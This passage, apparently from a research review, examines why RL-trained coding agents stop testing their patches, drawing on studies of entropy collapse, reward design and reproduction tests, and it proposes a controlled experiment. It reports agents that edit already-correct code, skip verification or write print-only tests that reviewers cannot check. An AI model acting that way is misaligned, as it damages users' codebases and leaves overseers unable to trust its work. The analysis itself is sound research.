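| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

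None of the changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks as before, because the 27 it newly solved were offset by 27 it no longer solved.

The results don't rule out a benefit from writing tests. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved fewer tasks when told not to write test files. Their pooled success rate fell by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.0 to a gain of 0.6. However, the instruction didn't reduce test writing on about 30% of tasks. If it affected success only by stopping agents from writing test files, the loss on the tasks where it did so would be about 3 points, with an interval from a loss of 7 to a gain of 1. The 6-point benefit in the earlier illustrations is at the high end of that range but still possible. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the two ways of working are equally effective.

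The savings were much clearer than the losses. Kimi's model calls per task fell from an average of 46.8 to 30.3, and input tokens fell by 49% for Kimi and 33% for DeepSeek. In a training run with a 60-turn limit, like that of Tang and colleagues, saving 17 turns would free more than a quarter of the allowed turns, which could outweigh a small benefit from the test files.

This experiment measures the value of writing new test files, which is only one kind of checking. An agent that wrote no test files could still run the repository's existing tests or try its patch with a one-line command. The count also depends on file names, so it misses a reproduction script called `repro.py`. Chen and colleagues ran each new prompt once per task and compared it with published results, some from other versions of the harness, so they don't attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

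### Giving agents a good test

The value of a test also depends on its quality. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, gave agents correct information that they would otherwise have had to find themselves. They tried five kinds of information, one at a time, on four sets of tasks. The table shows the share of bug-fixing tasks solved with each kind. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below, and covers all types of task:

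| Information supplied | Bugs fixed with correct information | Gain with information from a stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | – |
| Existing tests that must keep passing | 29.2% | +2 to +4 points |
| Where to edit | 37.1% | +6 to +12 points |
| Which functions to use | 37.7% | +8 to +14 points |
| Which code runs before the failure | 39.8% | +9 to +14 points |
| A test that reproduces the bug | 67.3% | +19 to +28 points |

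Giving the agent a reproduction test helped far more than anything else and nearly tripled the share of bugs fixed. But this was the benchmark's own hidden test, and the agent also got its source code and the command to run it. The agent therefore knew exactly what its patch had to do to pass, which no agent would know in ordinary training.

Li and colleagues replaced the test's code with a written summary of what the patch had to achieve that left out the test's assertions. The benefit shrank by only 4%, so most of the gain seems to come from clearer requirements. Running a test may be valuable mainly when writing it forces the agent to work out what the issue asks for.

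In the second experiment, a stronger model gathered the information without access to the hidden tests, and a weaker model used it to solve the task. A reproduction test written this way raised the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 points, so the hidden test's exact wording is not essential. But the weaker model also benefits from the stronger model's better reading of the issue, which is reflected in the test.

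When the same weak model did both jobs, no kind of information raised success by more than 4%. This setup is closer to that of an agent in training, which has to write its own tests. But an agent working alone was also free to reproduce the bug, so the result measures only the benefit of doing that work in a separate stage beforehand, not the benefit of testing over not testing.

The poor quality of agents' own tests helps explain the gap. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, only 20.5% of an agent's reproduction tests covered the issue fully. Another 55.5% missed some cases, 12.5% didn't reproduce the problem, and in the remaining 11.5% the agent didn't know how to run the repository. If most of an agent's tests are incomplete, the reward for writing them will be weak, even though better tests would be very useful.

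Agents also needed fewer test runs when they had a good test. With the benchmark's reproduction test, they ran an average of 4.7 test commands per task instead of 11.5, and read 4.4 files instead of 8.0. Testing could fall during training for a similar reason if the agent has learned to write better tests.

### Telling agents to reproduce the bug first

Asking an agent to reproduce a bug is a more direct test of the habit that training might erode. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on unfixed bugs and on bugs that the developers' patch had already fixed. On the fixed bugs, the right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, though the agent could still add tests or documentation.

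They tested five models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Given only the issue text, the agents made unnecessary changes to correct code in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then tried the other prompts on two of the models:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: bugs fixed | Sonnet 4.6: correct code left alone | GPT-5.4 mini: bugs fixed | GPT-5.4 mini: correct code left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 72.0% | 65.0% | 60.8% | 60.5% |
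| Edit the code to address the issue | 70.0% | 56.5% | 69.0% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 71.5% | 65.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 72.5% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 88.5% |

On genuine bugs, asking Sonnet to reproduce the problem first made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 mini's fix rate rose 6.7 percentage points with the same instruction, but it rose slightly more when the prompt only told the model to edit the code, so the gain may have nothing to do with reproduction. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

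On bugs that were already fixed, asking the agent to reproduce the bug didn't help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Sonnet's rollouts suggest why. With the instruction, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 70.0% of rollouts, up from 42.5%, and recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5%, up from 68.0%. But it left the code alone no more often than before.

Checking had little effect on the result until the agent was allowed to act on what it found. The reproduction prompt required the agent to fix the issue afterwards, without the option of finding nothing wrong. When the researchers added that option, Sonnet recognised fixed bugs about as often as before (81.0%), but left correct code alone in 80.5% of cases.

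The option to make no change made the agents more likely to leave bugs unfixed. The researchers also gave the agents 150 tasks with a faulty patch already in place, so the bug still needed work. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases with only the issue text and in 81.3% with the new prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. One likely reason is that a partial fix can pass a script based on the example in the issue and still fail in other cases. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that most agent-written reproductions miss something.

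Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning contributes to the unnecessary edits, because the training tasks almost always require a change. They didn't test this by training a model. The reward would do little to correct the habit, because when the repository already contains the right fix, an unnecessary edit that breaks none of the hidden tests earns the same reward as making no change. Checking in this case keeps the codebase cleaner, which the reward doesn't measure.

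### Regressions and evidence for reviewers

A pass/fail reward penalizes some regressions, since the hidden tests usually include existing tests that must keep passing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, giving agents a list of those tests raised the share of bugs fixed by 6 percentage points. But the same tests determined the score, so the list also made agents more likely to pass. The score doesn't include any damage that the hidden tests don't detect, which could happen in the DeepChem task.

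Such damage matters more when an agent keeps working on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the development history of seven open-source projects. It has 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. The agent has to build on its own earlier work instead of starting each task from a clean copy. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids regressions.

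The best of 12 models scored 38.0%, although frontier models score above 80% on isolated tasks. As the projects progressed, the agents kept adding working features at a steady rate but were worse at preventing regressions. Old errors affected later milestones and accumulated faster than the agents could fix them.

Deng and colleagues associate lasting progress with active exploration of the code and disciplined testing, and faster failure with blind trial and error and a lack of verification. These are correlations, and a stronger model might explore more, test more and make fewer mistakes. A controlled experiment could run the same model twice on each project, requiring it to run the existing tests after every milestone in only one run.

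If regular testing does prevent these failures, a reward based on a single task will miss much of testing's value. A trainer could instead score the agent over a series of tasks that build on earlier ones. This would still be an outcome reward, but a regression the agent introduced early could then lower its score on later tasks.

The value of evidence to reviewers is harder to measure. A reviewer usually wants to know whether a patch fixes the reported problem. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is direct evidence that it does, and the reviewer can read and rerun the test. Without such a test, the reviewer has to devise their own check or trust the agent.

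Many agent-written tests are poorly suited to this purpose. Chen and colleagues found that test files contained far more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 such print statements and 5 assertions. A print statement can help the agent understand the program, but a reviewer has to know what the output should be. In the DeepChem task, a reviewer reading the output of a script that prints the dataset's shape would have to work out whether nine rows is right. An assertion that the dataset has nine rows would state the expected result and fail if the bug returned.

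## Whether falling entropy causes skipped checks

The 45% drop in testing and the steep falls in entropy described earlier come from different training runs, so they don't show whether one causes the other. Low entropy might lead agents to skip checks, or the reward might cause both by reinforcing quick, untested fixes until the agent hardly does anything else. The two might also have separate causes, for example if training lowers entropy while reminders from the harness discourage testing.

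These explanations make different predictions about a training run in which checking would otherwise decline:

| Explanation | Trainer keeps entropy up but leaves the reward alone | Trainer changes the reward but forces entropy down |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy causes skipping | Checking stays common | Checking declines |
| The reward causes both | Checking declines | Checking stays common |
| Separate causes | Checking declines | Checking declines |

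The explanations can also combine. The reward might make checking rare, and low entropy might then keep the agent from rediscovering it. In that case, keeping entropy up would make the decline easier to reverse, but wouldn't prevent it.

Lower entropy makes common choices more common, whether those are running checks or skipping them. For example, if training squared the probability of each option and rescaled the results, an agent that ran the test suite in 85% of rollouts would then run it in 97%, but an agent that reproduced the bug in 6.7% would do so in only 0.5%. Du and colleagues' OpenHands agent started with these two rates, and both rose during training, so something other than this sharpening must have made it reproduce the bug more often. Low entropy is a more plausible cause of skipping for checks that were already rare before training.

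### When entropy and behaviour moved together

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two types of reward for training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to answer data analysis questions by writing and running code. One version was rewarded only for its final answers. For the other, half of the reward came from the final answer and half from the average score of the agent's steps. DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that could run its own code to check each step, scored the steps.

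With the outcome reward, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With the mixed reward, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The mixed reward also led to higher accuracy on two benchmarks, at 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. Pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, rose only with the mixed reward. Qiu and colleagues think the higher entropy probably explains this, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

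But the reward could have changed entropy and accuracy separately. DataPRM gives a score of 1 to a sound step, 0 to a step that ruins the attempt, and 0.5 to a step with a mistake the agent can recover from, such as guessing the wrong column name. In a ten-step attempt with nine sound steps, one recoverable mistake lowers the total reward by 0.025, half as much as a score of 0 would. This smaller penalty leaves room for some trial and error, which could keep entropy up directly.

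The step scores also provide a training signal in groups where every attempt gets the same outcome reward. With four attempts per group and an 80% success rate, about 41% of groups would be of this kind.

The main results also don't include how often the agent inspected its data or verified an answer. DataPRM did the checking during training, and an agent could earn higher step scores by making fewer mistakes, without checking more often.

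Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, did count a checking step. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to build web applications. A command called webshot builds the application, opens it in a browser and returns a screenshot, so the agent can see whether its edits worked. The researchers examined how the agent behaved at three points in the first 14 training steps, on tasks that required it to reproduce a web page from an image:

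| Measure | Steps 1–4 | Steps 8–11 | Steps 12–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that used webshot | 79.8% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
| Tool calls that repeated an earlier call with no change in between | 0.24% | 2.45% | 0.86% |
| Uses of "check" per 10,000 words | 60.1 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Token entropy | 0.452 nats (step 1) | 0.386 nats (step 9) | 0.433 nats (step 14) |

Entropy and webshot use fell together and recovered together, as we would expect if low entropy caused skipping. They recovered without a new reward or any special control of entropy, so a mild loss of this kind isn't necessarily hard to reverse.

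However, each period covered a different set of about 30 tasks, and some pages may need more screenshots than others. The standard error of the 12.9-point drop would be about 4 points if the rollouts were independent, but rollouts of the same task are likely to resemble each other, which would make the error larger. The entropy figures also cover every task in the batch, not just the page-reproduction tasks used for the behaviour counts.

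The average reward on these tasks fell in the same period, so harder tasks or a few bad updates could have affected entropy, reward and behaviour at once. The agent's score on a fixed set of 28 test tasks rose at every evaluation, so the dip caused no visible loss of ability on those tasks.

Repeated commands could also have caused some of the fall in entropy, because they are easy to predict and so lower the average token entropy. This effect was probably small. Even if the repeated calls had no entropy, the extra 2.2% of calls would lower the average by only about 0.01 nats, assuming typical length. The actual fall was 0.066 nats.

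The reward in this run came from a weighted checklist, adjusted for progress along the way, so the run doesn't test pass/fail training. On the page-reproduction tasks, the progress measure depended on the source files, and taking a screenshot earned no direct credit.

### Low entropy without lower accuracy

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found no consistent relationship between entropy and average accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The correlation was +0.42 on the 2024 AIME problems, +0.63 on a test of instruction following and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On four other mathematics benchmarks, it was between −0.15 and +0.09. If low entropy generally made models work badly, most of these correlations should be positive.

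The programming result doesn't mean that low entropy improves code. Training changes both entropy and skill over time, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The study traces the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. Models mostly write tokens that were already likely, so reinforcing them usually lowers entropy and penalising them usually raises it. This is consistent with the covariance account.

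To test this, the researchers trained one model without the tokens that had negative advantages and another without those that had positive ones. The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Advantages used in training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or positive | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Zero or negative | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

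The two models' entropy differed by a factor of about 60, but their average accuracy was almost the same. The higher-entropy model solved more problems at least once, so entropy still mattered for the variety of its answers.

A similar process in a coding agent would lower entropy whether or not the successful rollouts included tests. However, the experiments used single-turn math problems, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may behave differently.

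### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

An agent's reasoning can also get worse while its entropy stays steady. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure, called template collapse, in which the model words its reasoning in many ways but the reasoning no longer depends on the task.

They separate two kinds of variety:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is everything the model has seen so far, and $Z$ is the reasoning it writes next. $H(Z)$ measures how much that reasoning varies overall. $H(Z \mid X)$, which training logs usually approximate, measures how much it would vary if the model faced the same situation repeatedly. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation.

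Suppose there are four equally common kinds of bug and four plans, each of which fixes one kind. One agent picks a plan at random, whatever the bug is, so it has 1.39 nats of entropy for each bug and no mutual information between bug and plan. A second agent always picks the right plan, so it has zero entropy for each bug and 1.39 nats of mutual information. The total variety of plans is the same, but judging by a log of ordinary entropy, the first agent would look healthy and the second collapsed.

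To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers calculate how probable a piece of reasoning would be under each task in the batch. Reasoning that fits its own task should usually be most probable under that task. With 64 tasks, generic reasoning would match the right one 1.6% of the time. Their best measure of mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

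The proposed cause is weak feedback. When attempts at a task receive similar rewards, the reward contributes little to the update. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus still contributes as much as usual, and it acts on every task in the same way. Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The reward's contribution to the update grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the contribution from the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

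Uniform groups are therefore harmless only if the training objective has no such extra terms. If it has them, a task that every attempt fails can still push the model towards generic reasoning. The researchers reduced the problem by training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards, which improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

Under this mechanism, the entropy bonus can keep the model's wording varied even when its reasoning no longer depends on the task, so the logged entropy may look normal although the training has gone wrong.

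Template collapse doesn't necessarily reduce the number of checks, because the template might include one. It is more likely to make the checks less relevant. For example, an agent could run the repository's existing tests after every edit, even when those tests miss the bug, as they do in the DeepChem case. Wang and colleagues measure the agent's written reasoning, not its actions, so their results don't show how often agents run fewer checks or less relevant ones.

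### Entropy that erupts instead of collapsing

Much of the research on entropy collapse uses models that answer in a single turn. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) found a different pattern in agents that did household tasks in ALFWorld or shopped on WebShop, a simulated shopping website. Entropy first fell, then rose sharply, and then kept falling and rising. This happened with both GRPO and a related algorithm that also compares individual steps.

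Entropy falls early in training because the agent has to learn the exact format of its commands, which moves probability from many malformed outputs to a few valid ones.

The later rise comes from interference between updates. Successful and failed rollouts of an agent task often look very similar to the model, because they contain many of the same commands and observations. When training makes a failed rollout less likely, it can also make similar successful rollouts less likely. For a group of rollouts, the average change in log-probability is proportional to:

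$$\sum_j A_j c_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of rollout $j$, and $c_j$ measures how strongly an update to that rollout affects the group. Suppose one rollout succeeds, with $A_j = +1$ and $c_j = 0.2$, and another fails, with $A_j = -1$ and $c_j = 0.5$. The sum is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the group becomes less likely on average. If the model's most likely rollouts lose probability this way, its choices spread out and entropy rises.

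The agent then produces more varied rollouts, which interfere with each other less, so training can reinforce the successful ones again. As it does, entropy falls, the rollouts become more alike, and the next rise begins.

When entropy was high, the agents more often repeated sentences and, in WebShop, selected product features that weren't on the page. Selecting a feature without confirming that it exists resembles a skipped check, but here it became more common as entropy rose. Adding a training term that made the model represent successful and failed rollouts more differently helped stabilise training. With GRPO, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 2.8 points on ALFWorld and 3.1 points on WebShop.

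The main experiments didn't involve software repair, so coding agents may not go through the same cycles. Verma's first coding run, for example, collapsed within 30 steps. But the results suggest that agents can work carelessly even when their entropy isn't low.

### Measuring the choice itself

Low entropy can come from a good habit, such as testing every edit. An agent can also have high token entropy because it words its plan differently each time, yet always edit and then submit without testing.

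The agent's words aren't reliable evidence of checking either. In the *WebCoder* run, the agent used the word "check" 42% more often while it was using webshot less. In one rollout from this period, it cropped the reference image and opened the result twice, then did the same with a larger crop. All four attempts to look at the page returned a notice instead of the image.

A better method is to return an agent to the same point several times and record what it does next. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this with agents that search a repository for the files relevant to an issue. They restore the exact history up to a chosen step, let the agent continue, and group its next actions by the tool it uses and the file or other object it acts on. The entropy across those groups shows whether the agent still makes a real choice at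 that point.

Even within a single rollout, the agent chose different actions at some points and was effectively certain to repeat the same action at others. An average over the whole rollout can therefore hide the one choice that matters.

However, the researchers used only eight replays per point in their main analysis, which can miss a rare action. If an agent would run a test 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight replays would include one. The tasks also ended once the agent had found the relevant files, so the results don't cover the choice between testing a patch and submitting it.

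To estimate the value of testing at a particular point, a researcher compares outcomes when the agent tests there with outcomes when it doesn't. If the agent has completely stopped testing, its logs have no data for one side of the comparison. More rollouts won't help if they all skip the test too. Data from other agents or tasks would mix the effect of testing with differences in skill and difficulty. GRPO also lacks this comparison when every rollout skips the test.

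For such points, He and colleagues replace the agent's action with another one, execute it, and let the agent continue from the actual output. This fills the gap, but it measures the effect of a test that someone else imposed rather than one the agent chose, and an agent that isn't used to test results might make poor use of them.

The effects of individual steps were also too small to locate with a reasonable amount of compute. The researchers replayed rollouts from 190 points in 38 tasks, which took 12.7 hours, and still couldn't reliably identify which steps mattered. Language-model judgments of complete rollouts aren't a sound substitute, because showing the judges what happened later systematically changed which step they identified as at fault.

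### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary the reward and the entropy separately. One group of agents would train with a pass/fail reward, and another would also receive credit for progress. That credit shouldn't directly reward testing, because an increase in testing would then be weak evidence about the effect of entropy. SWE-MILE's credit for finding relevant files and repairing tests would be suitable.

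Within each group, some runs would let entropy change freely, some would hold it near its starting level, and some would push it down. *Revisiting Entropy* describes ways to do the last two. To push entropy down, the trainer can add a small penalty on it, which deepened the collapse in the paper's experiments. To hold entropy near a target, the trainer can give tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy is too low and more when it is too high. This kept entropy close to a target of 0.2 in the mathematics experiments.

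That control also changes how much the model learns from its successes, which might affect checking independently of entropy. The researchers should repeat at least some runs with a different control, such as REPO. Because average token entropy may not show how uncertain the agent is about whether to run tests, they should also replay the agent from points just after an edit and measure the entropy of its next action.

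All the agents should start from the same model and have the same generous turn limit, since a tight limit can by itself discourage testing. At regular intervals, each agent would attempt the same set of tasks, to avoid the changing mix of tasks that complicates the *WebCoder* results. The researchers would count the relevant files each agent read before its first edit, the bugs it reproduced before an edit, and the tests it ran after its last edit.

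Two rewards and three entropy settings make six conditions, and running each three times takes 18 training runs. If the share of rollouts with a test varies between identical runs by 5 percentage points, as scores did in some of Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, comparing the six high-entropy runs with the six low-entropy runs would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. A fall from 60% to 33% would be easy to detect, but a difference of 3 points would probably be missed.

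The design could also show whether the two factors interact. For example, keeping entropy up might preserve testing only when the reward gives credit for progress. To find out whether lost testing habits are hard to recover, the researchers could then train all 18 models further with the same reward and entropy control, and compare how quickly testing returns.

A pilot without training would take much less compute. Researchers could take a model that has stopped testing and raise its sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly across possible tokens. If testing depends on one token with a probability of 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would increase that to about 4.5%. If the agent then ran useful tests, the habit would still be present but too unlikely to appear in most rollouts. If it only made more mistakes, greater randomness alone would not be enough to restore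 the habit.
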